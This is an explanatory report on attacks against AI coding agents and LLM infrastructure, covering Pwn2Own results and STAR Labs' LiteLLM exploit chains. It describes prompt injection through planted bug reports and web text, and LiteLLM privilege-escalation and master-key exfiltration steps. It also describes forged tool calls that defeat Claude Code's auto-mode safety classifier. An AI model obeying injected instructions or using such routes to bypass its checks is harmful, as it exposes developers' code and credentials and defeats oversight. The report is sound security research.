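# Attacks on AI coding agents and LLM infrastructure: what hacking contests, case reports, experiments and incidents show

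## How coding agents, gateways, model servers and GPU containers fit together

An AI coding agent is a program that lets a language model read a software project, edit its files and run commands for a developer. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The model only produces text. Ordinary software collects the material the model reads, sends it to a machine that runs the model, and acts on the reply. Attackers who exploit flaws in this software can steal source code and credentials or take control of the machines it runs on.

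Several programs, often from different makers, can sit between the developer and the model. A company that uses many models may add an LLM gateway, a proxy server that gives its staff one address for all of them. If the company runs some models itself, an inference server loads each model and answers requests to it. That server often runs in a container, a packaged program that the host computer keeps apart from its other programs. Another tool gives the container access to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the computing. Not every setup has all of these parts, and a developer working alone often sends requests straight from the agent to OpenAI or Anthropic.

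| Component | What an attacker wants from it | Who can send it input |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor) | Source code, access tokens, the developer's computer | The developer, and anyone who can write text or files that the agent reads |
| LLM gateway (LiteLLM) | Keys for every model provider, the prompts passing through | Every person and application with an account, and anyone who can reach its network address |
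| Inference server (Ollama, LM Studio, vLLM, Triton) | Other users' prompts, the server's credentials, a position inside the company network | The gateway, or anyone at all if the operator leaves the server exposed |
| GPU container tool (NVIDIA Container Toolkit) | The host machine and everything else running on it | Whoever supplies or controls a container |

### The agent builds a prompt

Suppose a developer opens a project and asks the agent to fix a bug in the code that reads dates. The harness, which is the software around the model, starts by building the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex the prompt is a list of items, each with a role that sets how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from most weight to least, are system, developer, user and assistant. The list includes standing instructions for the model, the tools it may request,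 a description of the sandbox, instructions from the user's own files, and the name of the current folder. The request to fix the bug comes last.

The model then either answers or makes a tool call, a structured request such as "read this file" or "run this command". The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This loop may run hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the developer.

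The contents of every file the agent opens end up in the same text as the developer's instructions. An attacker who can place a sentence in a code comment, bug report or web page can try to give the model orders. This is prompt injection, which Anthropic defines in its Claude Code documentation as an attempt to override or manipulate an assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text.

The roles help somewhat, but they don't isolate one kind of text from another. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection because a database can accept commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, so training it to favour instructions over data, or marking which text is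 data, imposes the distinction on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that it may never be possible to stop prompt injection completely. The NCSC prefers to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a system that outsiders can trick into using its authority for their benefit.

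### The gateway adds a key

The finished prompt then leaves the developer's computer. Bolin notes that users can configure where Codex sends its requests, and a company can choose a gateway. LiteLLM, a gateway that companies run on their own machines, offers one address for more than 100 model providers. Each developer gets a virtual key, a password for the gateway with its own budget, rate limit and list of permitted models. The gateway checks the virtual key, records the cost, and forwards the request with the real provider key, which the developer never sees.

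A gateway keeps provider keys off dozens of laptops by storing them all in one place. LiteLLM's *Quickstart* describes a setup in which a database holds the models, keys and spending records. One secret encrypts the provider keys that administrators enter. A second, the master key, authorises every management request and by default is also the administrator's password. Encryption protects the provider keys if someone copies only the database, but it does much less against someone who controls the running gateway, because the gateway has to decrypt the keys to use them.

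A stolen virtual key is a modest loss, limited by the key's budget if it has one. The serious bugs let the holder of a virtual key act as an administrator, or let in someone with no key. The prompts are also valuable because they contain source code that the agent has pasted in.

### The inference server runs the model

The gateway passes the request to a commercial provider or, in this example, to the company's own inference server. Ollama and LM Studio are popular for running models on a personal machine, while vLLM and NVIDIA's Triton serve many users at once. Their makers mostly let the operator decide who can reach the server. Ollama requires no authentication on its local interface, which is reasonable as long as only programs on the same computer can connect. However, Ollama is very commonly exposed on the internet, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own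 Berlin 2026* (2026).

Setting an API key on a vLLM server protects only some of its functions, according to vLLM's *Security* page. Anyone who can connect may still be able to use the others without a key, including some that run the model, pause it or replace its weights. When vLLM runs across several machines, the traffic between them is also insecure by default. The developers recommend an isolated network and a proxy that allows only requests for the functions users need.

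NVIDIA expects much the same of Triton's operators. Its *Secure Deployment Considerations* describes a typical installation in which a gateway handles access control and Triton receives "only trusted, validated requests". NVIDIA also tells operators to treat values inside a request as untrusted, even when the sender has logged in. A gateway can verify who sent a link to an image without establishing what will happen when the server opens it.

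Some models accept pictures, and the inference server will download a picture from a link in the prompt. That link is the usual route to server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests to an address of their choice. If the link leads to an address inside the company network, the server may fetch something the attacker could not reach directly. A common target is the cloud metadata service, an internal address from which a rented machine can often obtain its own credentials. vLLM lets operators list the websites from which the server may download. Its developers also suggest turning off redirects, because a permitted site could otherwise send the server to a forbidden address.

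Model files pose a different danger because some formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain code that runs during loading. Loading such a file from an untrusted source is called unsafe deserialization. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* for its model-optimisation software warns that this can give an attacker arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program they choose on the target. Security researchers call it remote code execution when the attacker does this over a network or through supplied content.

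vLLM loads files from its cache folder without checking whether anyone has altered them, and some of those files are in formats that can run code. Its developers therefore tell operators to protect the folder as carefully as the program itself. Triton goes further by design: some of its components run code that comes with the model, using whatever files, credentials and network access the process has. For such a server, permission to add a model is permission to run a program.

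An attacker may also learn how another user's prompt begins without taking over the server. vLLM reuses earlier work when two prompts start with the same words, and the faster reply can reveal the match. In research cited by vLLM's developers, response times distinguished matching from non-matching prompts almost perfectly when the shared opening was only eight tokens, the word fragments that models process. Adding a secret value for each customer prevents this leak, but the developers say vLLM does not isolate customers who share one server process.

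### The container reaches the GPU

Containers are lighter than virtual machines because they share the host's operating system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. A container normally can't access the host's GPU. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which NVIDIA's *Overview* describes as a collection of libraries and utilities, provides that access.

In a common setup, described in NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the toolkit wraps runC, the program that creates and starts containers. The wrapper adds a small program, called a hook, to the container's startup instructions. runC creates the container, then runs the hook before anything inside the container starts. The hook reads the container's configuration to work out which GPUs the container should have, then calls another tool to add them.

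The hook does this work on the host, with more privileges than the container, which a stranger may have built. If the container's contents can influence what the hook does, the stranger's code may run on the host. Trend Micro points out that the attacker first needs access to a container. Any customer of a cloud service that runs customers' own containers already has that access. Elsewhere, an attacker could gain it through a flaw in the inference server.

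### The tool call comes back

The model replies with a tool call, a request to open the file that handles dates. The gateway passes it back to the harness, which opens the file on the developer's computer. Nothing in the loop that Bolin describes proves that the model wrote the tool call, so an attacker who controls the gateway could insert one, and the harness would treat it like any other.

Permission prompts partly determine what happens next. These are the questions a coding agent asks its user before taking a risky action or trusting a project folder. According to Anthropic, the agent in Claude Code's manual mode starts with read-only permissions and asks before it edits files or runs most commands. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode in the terminal, a separate model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it judges unsafe.

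A permission prompt protects users only if they answer it well. Claude Code asks before its file tools go outside the project folder, but a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Users also get tired of being asked, which Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* calls "approval fatigue". Trend Micro's account of the 2026 contest adds that users may be unable to judge the risks that agents ask them to accept.

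A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system limits the files, network addresses and programs a process can reach, so it relies less on anyone's judgement. Anthropic's engineers argue that it must restrict both files and the network. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out the developer's SSH keys, which are files used to log in to other machines. It could also tamper with the system and escape the sandbox if its file access were unrestricted. In the company's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%.

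Some tools run outside that protection. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard whose specification warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". One such server might let the agent look up the original bug report in the company's tracker. The agent often starts the server as a local process, possibly with the agent's own privileges. The MCP project's security policy notes that a malicious local server can already run any code, because the user has started it. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, so MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code can also read a list of MCP servers from a file inside the project, so a downloaded project can propose programs for the developer's computer to run, though a separate prompt normally asks for approval first.

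### Attacks through the model and attacks around it

Some attacks on this chain work by putting instructions in text the model reads. For example, a stranger could file the bug report about dates and add a paragraph telling any AI agent to include the project's passwords in its public reply. If the model follows that instruction, the harness posts the reply with a tool it has permission to use, and every program has worked as intended.

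Other attacks don't involve the model's judgement. For example, a harness might read a settings file as soon as the developer opens a folder, and start a helper program named in that file before asking whether to trust the folder. An attacker who controls the file could then run a program before the model receives any input. This is an ordinary software bug, as is a gateway accepting a forged key.

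Many real attacks combine the two. Hidden text on a web page might cause the model to request a command that looks harmless, while a bug makes the harness check only the first half of the command before running all of it. GCVE's *CWE 918* includes a real case from 2023 in which prompt injection against a framework for building LLM applications made the service fetch data from an address the attacker chose.

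Security catalogues cover both kinds of flaw. A CVE number identifies a single vulnerability, while a CWE number identifies a type of weakness, such as MITRE's *CWE-918* for SSRF or CWE-1427 for prompt injection. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix is available when someone demonstrates or uses it. However, persuading a model to misbehave does not always count as a vulnerability. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) summarises the rules of that hacking contest, which exclude tricks that make a model misbehave without crossing a security boundary. A security boundary is a limit the software is supposed to enforce, such as the one between a project folder and the rest of the computer.

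The two routes also require different evidence and different fixes. One working demonstration shows that an ordinary bug exists, and a patch can remove it. Whether a model follows a planted instruction can vary with the model, the wording and the attempt, so a single success is weak evidence of how often the attack would work. Vendors also cannot be confident that a patch will remove the model's susceptibility. Limiting what the harness will do when the model follows a planted instruction is more dependable.

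## Pwn2Own results, 2025 and 2026

Pwn2Own is a contest in which security researchers break into commercial products on stage for cash. It is run by the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a part of the security company Trend Micro that buys vulnerabilities from outside researchers year-round. The contest became known for attacks on browsers, phones and operating systems, and ZDI added AI products in May 2025. Because ZDI judges every entry under written rules, the results are a good starting point for judging how breakable AI products are, though they are easy to misread.

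### From registration to disclosure

Before the contest, contestants pick a product from ZDI's list, find bugs in it, write an exploit and register. The registration deadline for Berlin in 2026 was a week before the contest opened. ZDI then draws lots to set the order of the attempts. Each contestant has a limited time to make the exploit work on a fully updated copy of the product. An attempt can fail because the exploit works only some of the time or because the vendor fixed the bug that week.

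The draw affects prize money because the first success against a product earns the full prize and later ones earn less. Contestants hacked Windows 11 five times in Berlin in 2026. The first team earned $30,000 and the fifth $7,500, though both got three points towards the overall title, Master of Pwn. Childs, who writes ZDI's contest announcements, points out that a researcher with a bad draw can still collect the most points.

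Contestants earn the full amount only if their bugs are also new. If the vendor already knew of a bug, or an earlier contestant had used it, ZDI records a collision and pays less. Sometimes only some of the bugs in a chain collide. In 2026, two researchers from a team called Out of Bounds hacked Ollama with a chain that included one bug from a previous attempt, and they still earned $28,000.

A collision is therefore a successful attack. The exploit worked on a fully updated product, so a criminal with the same bug would have got in too.

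ZDI passes the bugs to the vendors, who have 90 days to release updates before it publishes the details (Muncaster, 2026, *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One*). In the meantime, Trend Micro can block the attacks for its own customers. The company says this head start averages 115 days across everything ZDI discloses (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*). It therefore has a commercial reason to make the contest look dramatic. This casts little doubt on the individual results, since a vendor would quickly object if ZDI announced a bug that didn't exist.

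### What the AI rules demand

An entry against an AI product succeeds only if the contestant's own code runs on the target. Where the attack may start depends on the product. For databases and inference servers, the contestant attacks from a laptop. For the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the attack starts inside a specially made container image and must reach the host's operating system. For a coding agent, the contestant controls something the agent might encounter in ordinary work, such as a web page, a repository or a media file. The victim must also be using the agent in a common way.

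The rules for coding agents also exclude jailbreaks that cross no security boundary and bugs that need an unsafe or permission-less mode, in which the agent acts without asking its user. Misleading displays are out of scope unless they concern a permission prompt, so a prompt that shows the user one command while the agent runs another could qualify.

These exclusions make sense for a contest. A user who has switched off the permission prompts has already agreed to let the agent run commands, so it is hard to say what boundary an attacker then crosses. However, the rules leave out plenty of real harm. A planted bug report that gets an agent to post a project's passwords needs no code execution and could not win a prize. The contest also doesn't test what happens to developers who turn the prompts off because they find them tiresome.

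ZDI made a similar choice for Megatron Bridge, an NVIDIA program that converts models between the formats used for training and for sharing. ZDI excluded unsafe deserialization of pickle files and anything that depends on the setting "trust_remote_code=true", which tells the software to run Python code that comes with a model. Both dangers are well known, so a contestant could have won without discovering anything new. Four entries still broke Megatron Bridge in 2026. One used a path traversal bug, which lets a file name lead outside its intended folder, and another exploited an overly broad list of permitted items.

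### Berlin, 2025 and 2026

Pwn2Own's first contest with AI targets, held in Berlin in May 2025, had six of them. Entries against them earned $140,000 of the $1,078,750 that ZDI paid out and accounted for seven of the 28 zero-days. One of the seven was a critical memory bug in Redis, a database that many AI applications use.

For 2026, ZDI split AI into four categories: databases, coding agents, local inference and NVIDIA products. The new list included Chroma, a database that searches stored text by meaning, and Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, which ZDI counted as a coding agent. Childs (2026) reported the results day by day from 14 to 16 May in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*. The table totals them by product, counts partial collisions as collisions and omits an LM Studio entry that its team withdrew.

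| Target | Attempts | Full wins | Collisions | Failures | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | $90,000 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |
| LiteLLM | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | $65,750 |
| LM Studio | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Ollama | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $28,000 |
| Chroma | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $20,000 |
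| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $0 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | $75,000 |
| NVIDIA Megatron Bridge | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | $42,500 |
| **Total** | **26** | **14** | **9** | **3** | **$496,250** |

Of the 26 attempts, 23 worked, compared with 13 of 18 against everything else in the contest, such as browsers, operating systems and Microsoft's servers.

The AI entries took 38% of the $1,298,250 in prizes, up from 13% the year before. The true share may be slightly higher, because the prizes Childs lists for the third day add up to $10,000 less than that day's increase in the contest's running total.

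AI products accounted for a larger share of the bugs than of the prize money. The contest produced 47 zero-days. Childs's counts of new bugs in successful entries outside the AI categories add up to 21, which leaves 26 in AI products. That is more than half, compared with a quarter in 2025. ZDI paid an average of about $19,000 for each new bug in an AI product and about $38,000 for each of the others.

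Compass Security, whose team also broke Cursor, took over Codex with a single bug. The number of bugs in a chain is a poor guide to how strong a product is, though. The Singapore company STAR Labs chained five bugs to break LM Studio on the first day, and Childs reports that three researchers from OtterSec broke it with one on the second. There may well have been a shorter way in that STAR Labs never needed to look for.

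The 26 attempts were also not fully independent. Only 14 teams or individuals made them, and four teams made 14 of the attempts. The 11 attempts on coding agents came from six teams. A team with a technique that works on Codex is likely to try something similar on Cursor and Claude Code, so several entries in the table may reflect the same technique.

All four entries against Anthropic's products were collisions. Three of them targeted Claude Code, and all three worked, so the collisions don't show that it held up better than Codex. On the first day, Viettel Cyber Security, a Vietnamese company, used a bug that Anthropic already knew about. On the third, Compass Security's bug matched one from a previous attempt, and a researcher from Out of Bounds used one that someone had already disclosed. The three entries may have relied on the same bug. Each earned $20,000, as much as the second full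 win against Codex.

### Ireland, October 2026

In *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, Childs (2026) announced new entry rules for the autumn contest in Cork, blaming an "overwhelming amount of registrations" and last-minute entries at the Berlin contest. Entrants now needed to have earned a total of at least $15,000 from ZDI, through earlier contests or its regular bug-buying programme. ZDI could still admit up to ten newcomers it judged promising, and said it would close registration at 80 entries.

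ZDI announced more than 60 entries when the contest opened on 6 October, which was below the cap, so the cap probably turned nobody away. The $15,000 rule may have turned some applicants away, but people who knew they didn't qualify would have had little reason to apply.

Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) lists 21 entries in the first day's draw, five of them against AI products. Two targeted LiteLLM, and one each targeted Codex, Chroma and the Oracle database. The top prize was $20,000 for Chroma and $40,000 for each of the others. An attempt on Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for spreading inference across many machines, was scheduled for the next morning.

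Muncaster's selection of first-day successes includes three of the five. Taisic Yun of the company Xint combined two bugs in LiteLLM to get a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker run commands on it. A team from VinSOC used five zero-days against the Oracle database. The Japanese company Ikotas Labs broke Codex with one bug that let it insert an extra argument into a command.

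Ikotas Labs also compromised the Oracle database later in the contest, according to *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн* (Antipov, 2026). The only attempt on that database in May had failed, but this success came within five months. A failed attempt shows only that one exploit didn't work in the time allowed, so it is weak evidence that a target is secure. In Berlin, for example, one team failed against the NVIDIA Container Toolkit and two others succeeded.

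Contestants at the Irish contest demonstrated 98 zero-days across all seven categories and won $1,262,000, compared with 73 and $1,024,000 a year earlier. Much of the prize money went to attacks on phones. Ikotas Labs won the contest with $361,000, including $300,000 for a single attack on Google's Pixel 10.

### How the contestants found their bugs

According to Trend Micro (2026), every team in Berlin used language models for some part of its work. All the teams reported a high rate of false positives when searching for bugs, meaning flaws flagged by the model that did not exist or could not be exploited. Trend Micro adds that traditional security research has the same problem, and that the teams valued the models more for speed than for accuracy.

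An unreliable model can still be very useful for finding bugs, because a researcher can usually test its leads. Coding agents and local inference servers run on an ordinary computer, so a wrong lead wastes only the time it takes to try it. If a model produces 50 leads in an afternoon and 45 are worthless, the researcher still has five bugs that might have taken weeks of reading to find unaided. The trade-off is much worse for a vendor that receives the same 50 leads as bug reports from strangers.

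Still, it is unclear how much the models contributed to the Berlin result. Trend Micro is relaying the teams' own accounts, and "some part" of the work could mean anything from finding the bug to tidying the final script. Every team used a model, so there is no comparison group. Contestants also broke AI products in 2025, when the models were much weaker.

Whatever the models contributed in May, they could probably contribute more by the autumn. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the company XBOW took six days to build a working attack on Google's Chrome browser with AI assistance. The attack linked three bugs and ended with code execution on Windows. Most of the AI products in the contest have not had Chrome's many years of attention from attackers or its large security team.

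Google's figures suggest that the large number of entries in Berlin was part of a wider increase. The company's count of newly disclosed vulnerabilities, cited by Muncaster, rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Half of the vulnerabilities that Google thought AI had probably found allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the rest. This could mean that models are good at finding serious bugs, but it could equally mean that people ask them to look for serious bugs because those earn the most.

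### Who enters, and which products they attack

A success at Pwn2Own is very strong evidence that someone could take over that version of the product on that day, under the contest's rules. It is hard to conclude more, because the contest records only the people who found something. If 30 researchers spent a month on Cursor and two succeeded, the results table would look the same as if only two had tried. The AI entries had an 88% success rate mostly because people register exploits they have already seen work.

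Prizes influence where researchers look, but large ones do not always attract attempts. In Berlin, ZDI offered $250,000 for an escape from Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines, and $100,000 for one from Firecracker, a prize that Amazon's cloud business had helped to increase. It also offered an extra $50,000 to anyone who could both break an Office application and misuse its Copilot assistant. Nobody attempted any of these. In Ireland, no team registered for the iPhone 17, which carried a prize of up to $300,000. LiteLLM, at $40,000, attracted three attempts in Berlin and at least two more in Ireland.

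Researchers presumably weigh the prize against the weeks of work they expect to spend. If so, the high number of entries against AI products is some evidence that they are easier to break than Hyper-V or an iPhone. The contest supports this rough comparison only because the gaps in both prize and turnout are so large. It can't be used to rank Codex and Cursor, which had top prizes of $40,000 and $30,000, with five attempts on one and two on the other. A popular product may also attract more entries because more researchers have it installed.

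Researchers are also unlikely to enter an exploit in Pwn2Own if it is worth more elsewhere. They can report the bug to the vendor's own reward programme, or sell it to a buyer who doesn't intend to get it fixed.

Frequent updates remove some entries before the contest begins. Coding agents change quickly, and an exploit ready on 7 May had to keep working through every release until its turn, which could be as late as 16 May. A vendor can break an exploit accidentally by rewriting the code around the bug. A product that changes every few days may therefore have fewer successful entries than one that changes every few months, even if both contain equally many bugs at any given moment. New releases also bring new bugs, however. Childs doesn't give reasons for failures or withdrawals, so his posts don't show how often updates broke exploits.

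Luck in the draw also affects the split between full wins and collisions. If two teams have the same new bug, the team that goes first gets a full win and the other gets a collision. Both results show that the product was breakable, so it is better to count them separately only when working out how many different bugs there were.

The results also exclude researchers who did not get to compete. The Pwn2Own Ireland rules favour people ZDI has paid before, most of whom learned their trade on browsers, phones and office equipment. They may look for familiar bugs, such as memory errors and badly checked input, and pay less attention to weaknesses peculiar to language models. The requirement for code execution also steers them towards those familiar bugs.

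Even a complete count of exploitable bugs would not show how often criminals use them. Muncaster mentions research which found that attackers had exploited just 1% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities. But attackers did use the SharePoint bugs that contestants demonstrated in Berlin in 2025, as Childs notes in his announcement for 2026. Large organisations rely on SharePoint servers and often leave them reachable from the internet. The same is true of some LLM gateways and inference servers, but much less true of a coding agent on a laptop.

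### What collisions suggest about the bugs that remain

Nine of the 23 successful AI entries in Berlin were full or partial collisions, compared with one of the 13 successful entries against other products. If researchers keep finding the same bugs, there may be few left to find.

Ecologists use this kind of reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch. If the first catch has *a* fish and the second has *b*, of which *m* are marked, the lake holds roughly *a* × *b* / *m* fish. Similarly, if two teams each found ten bugs in a software product, the method would suggest a total of about 20 bugs if five were found by both teams, and about 100 if only one was.

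The method assumes that the two catches are independent and that every fish is equally easy to catch. Both assumptions are doubtful here, because some bugs are much easier to find than others and every team in Berlin had help from language models, quite possibly the same ones. Teams that ask similar models to look for similar flaws will tend to find the same bugs first, which raises the overlap and makes the formula's estimate too low. The collisions may show that the easy bugs are running out while providing very little evidence about the hard ones.

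Many of the collisions were also with bugs the vendor already knew about. A company that receives a lot of bug reports will already know about many of the bugs contestants bring, and if it is slow to fix them, they will still work at the contest. A high collision rate for Claude Code could come from there being few bugs to find, a busy reporting programme or slow fixes, and the contest results can't distinguish between these explanations.

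The numbers for individual products are small, but they don't suggest that researchers have run out of bugs to find. Three entries in Berlin broke Codex with bugs that counted as new, and Ikotas Labs broke it again in October. Xint broke LiteLLM five months after Berlin, even though two of the three LiteLLM entries there were collisions, which would suggest that few bugs were left. Vendors also introduce new bugs as they add features. Trend Micro expects a larger and messier contest next year, partly because software written with AI assistance is leaving similar code in unrelated projects, so a researcher who finds a flaw in one can look for it in the others.

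## Four exploit chains against the LiteLLM gateway

STAR Labs, the Singapore company that broke LM Studio in Berlin, also planned to attack LiteLLM at Pwn2Own. Its *Race Against The Patch* is the fullest public account of preparing for the contest. It describes how the team built exploit chains for four successive LiteLLM versions in the spring of 2026, while BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, kept fixing the bugs the chains relied on. Every chain let the team run its own code on the gateway. The team's registration for the LiteLLM attack then fell through because of submission limits and the number of entrants.

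### Roles and the contest's starting point

LiteLLM gives every account a role. A proxy admin controls the whole gateway, including its users, models and settings. An internal user, the usual role for ordinary staff, can send requests to models and create virtual keys, while a viewer can only read.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that a request has to pass two checks. The gateway first checks whether the caller may use the route, which is a server address for one function, such as updating an account. The code behind the route then checks what the caller may do there, such as whose account they may update. Proxy admins can use every route.

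ZDI gave contestants an internal user's key. This is a realistic starting point, because a company that uses LiteLLM gives such keys to many of its developers, and any of them could leak one. An admin's key would have made the contest pointless, since LiteLLM lets admins run programs on the gateway by design. flex0geek's *How I Got the RCE and Lost the Slot* (2026), a blog post by another entrant, quotes the conditions: a default configuration with the master key set, no MCP servers and no outside login services. STAR Labs also had several bugs that needed no key, but they depended on unusual settings, and ZDI required the default ones.

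### Version 1.82.3: a database error made the caller an admin

The team began before ZDI had confirmed these conditions, so its first chain assumed an attacker with no key.

LiteLLM has an optional setting that keeps the gateway working when its database is down. The gateway can't look up keys during an outage, so it lets requests through without checking their keys. But it gave those requests the identity of the default proxy admin, and it treated any database error during the key check as an outage.

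An attacker could cause those errors by flooding the gateway with invented keys. By default, the gateway had only ten database connections, made a new lookup for every unfamiliar key, and didn't limit the number of attempts, so the flood could use up the connections. If another request arrived at the right moment, its key check would fail while the database could still save changes, and the attacker could create a genuine admin key.

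Someone who turns on this setting accepts that strangers might use a model for free during an outage, but the setting also makes those strangers administrators, which the person did not agree to. The code could have given unchecked requests the lowest role instead of the highest.

Once the attacker was an admin, they could run code in two ways. One was through a function for testing prompt templates, which are texts with gaps for the program to fill in. LiteLLM filled the gaps using Jinja2, a library that can also evaluate expressions, without turning on its restricted mode. A template could therefore call Python's functions for running commands.

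The other way was through guardrails, the checks that LiteLLM applies to prompts and replies. Admins can write their own in Python. LiteLLM tried to make this safe by rejecting code containing forbidden words and by removing Python's built-in functions. But it also supplied helper functions, such as one for fetching web pages, that still carried references to the built-in functions. STAR Labs followed these references to the built-in functions, using names that weren't forbidden.

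X41 D-Sec's *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* (2026) describes a different way to get past the same list, by assembling the forbidden words from fragments while the code is running. Obsidian found that the function for saving a guardrail, as opposed to testing one, had no list of forbidden words and left the built-in functions in place. BerriAI eventually replaced the list with RestrictedPython, a library for limiting what Python code can do.

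STAR Labs lost this chain because X41 published the guardrail flaw, BerriAI fixed the template flaw, and ZDI ruled that the database setting would be off.

### Version 1.83.7: a permission hidden in the metadata

From here on the team knew it would have an internal user's key, and the problem was to turn it into an admin's.

A virtual key can carry a list of extra routes that its holder may use. Only an admin should be able to set this list, so LiteLLM checked for it when a user requested a new key. But it checked only the top level of the request. Requests also have a metadata section, where users can store almost anything, and the code that enforced permissions later read the list from there. An internal user could therefore put the list in the metadata, and LiteLLM would save it.

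The list also allowed more than it appeared to, because LiteLLM matched routes by prefix. Permission for the user accounts route therefore covered every function under it, including the one for updating an account.

That function also had a flaw. It checked that users were updating their own accounts, but not which details they were changing, so an internal user could change their role to proxy admin. LiteLLM already had a rule against this in the function for creating accounts, but nobody had added it to the function for updating them.

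Obsidian had reported the role flaw in February, together with a simpler way to reach it. At that time a user could request extra routes at the top level of the request. BerriAI blocked that in April, and STAR Labs found the metadata trick by studying a patch that contained the new check. Obsidian also noticed that administrators of a single organisation within a gateway could already reach the update function legitimately.

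### Version 1.83.10: an invitation to the admin's account

BerriAI then stopped ordinary users from changing their roles. The two flaws in route permissions remained, so the team could still reach admin functions and only needed another way to become an admin.

It found one in the invitation system. A user could create a team, become its administrator and add the gateway's default proxy admin as a member. LiteLLM let a team's administrator issue an invitation link for any member, without checking whether that member had a more powerful role. The function that accepted the link required no login and returned the invited person's actual key, so anyone with the link could get the proxy admin's key.

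The exploit had to pause for 65 seconds because LiteLLM caches account details for a minute and wouldn't pick up the admin's new team membership until the cached copy expired.

The invitation link gave out an existing credential without requiring a login, and whoever issued the link could choose whose credential it was. Skipping the login would be reasonable if the link only let a new colleague choose a password. BerriAI's fix required proof of a valid session as well as the link.

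### Version 1.83.14: the master key as a logging password

With the invitation route closed, the team gave up on becoming an admin and went after the master key, which authorises everything an admin can do.

LiteLLM can send records of its requests to Langfuse, a service for monitoring AI applications. An internal user can set up a virtual key to use their own Langfuse account by supplying an address and a password. LiteLLM also accepts a reference to an environment variable in place of the password. Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to a program, and administrators use them to keep secrets out of configuration files. They usually store the master key in one.

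An internal user could therefore enter a reference to the master key's variable as their Langfuse password. LiteLLM saved the reference as ordinary text. When the user later sent a request through the Langfuse feature, the gateway looked up the master key and sent it to whatever address the user had supplied.

BerriAI had fixed almost the same flaw on 13 April by rejecting references in requests to a model. References saved with a virtual key went through different code that lacked this check. The later fix rejected them before they reached the database. This chain was the simplest, needing three steps and no extra route permissions.

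### Why admins can run programs

The last three chains end by registering an MCP server. Some MCP servers are local programs that the gateway starts, so an admin who registers a local server chooses a program for the gateway to run.

LiteLLM restricts the choice to a list of approved programs, but the list includes Python, Node.js and Docker, which will run whatever code the admin gives them. A comment in LiteLLM's source calls this "an accepted residual risk since these endpoints require PROXY_ADMIN". The program runs with the gateway's privileges, which in the official container usually means root, the account with full control.

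There is a case for accepting the risk, since administrators of other server software can often install plug-ins that run code, and a list that excluded Python and Node.js would exclude many useful MCP servers. Requiring an admin role was also an improvement. LiteLLM's developers say that before a fix in April, anyone with a valid key could reach the functions that start these programs. Obsidian calls the current design a trade-off rather than a bug, and found it still in place in version 1.88.0.

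The drawback is that any flaw that makes someone an admin also lets them take over the gateway. The second half of these chains, from admin to takeover, was not a bug to fix, so after BerriAI broke one chain by fixing its first half, the chain worked again a few days later with a new first half.

Obsidian also demonstrated that an attacker who has compromised a LiteLLM gateway can take control of a developer's computer. Its researchers set up Claude Code to reach its model through the gateway, with auto mode on. When the developer typed "hello", the gateway replaced the model's reply with a forged tool call. Claude Code then asked its safety classifier whether the call was acceptable, but that request also went through the gateway, so the attacker could alter what the classifier received. Auto mode therefore offers little protection if the attacker controls the connection to the classifier.

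### The patch race

The table gives STAR Labs' dates for the versions it attacked.

| Version | Released in 2026 | Days since the previous release | How the attacker gained an admin's powers | What ended the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82.3 | 17 March | not given | Database errors during the key check | ZDI ruled out the setting; X41 published one flaw and BerriAI fixed another |
| 1.83.7 | 19 April | 5 | Route permissions in metadata, then a change of role | A check on who can change roles |
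| 1.83.10 | 28 April | 9 | The same permissions, then an invitation for the admin | A session check on invitations |
| 1.83.14 | 2 May | 4 | A saved reference to the master key | Rejection of such references |
| 1.83.14, patch 3 (contest version) | 8 May | 6 | The same reference | Nothing before the contest |

STAR Labs uses "window" to mean the time between a release and the one before it, not how long an exploit kept working. Its list includes two versions it didn't attack, each released 14 days after the previous one. The exploit for 1.83.7 worked on the latest listed version for nine days, until 1.83.10 appeared, and the exploit for 1.83.10 did so for four days. Sources disagree about some release dates. Obsidian dates 1.83.14 to 25 April, while The Hacker News (2026) notes that GitHub, where BerriAI publishes the code, lists it under 2 May.

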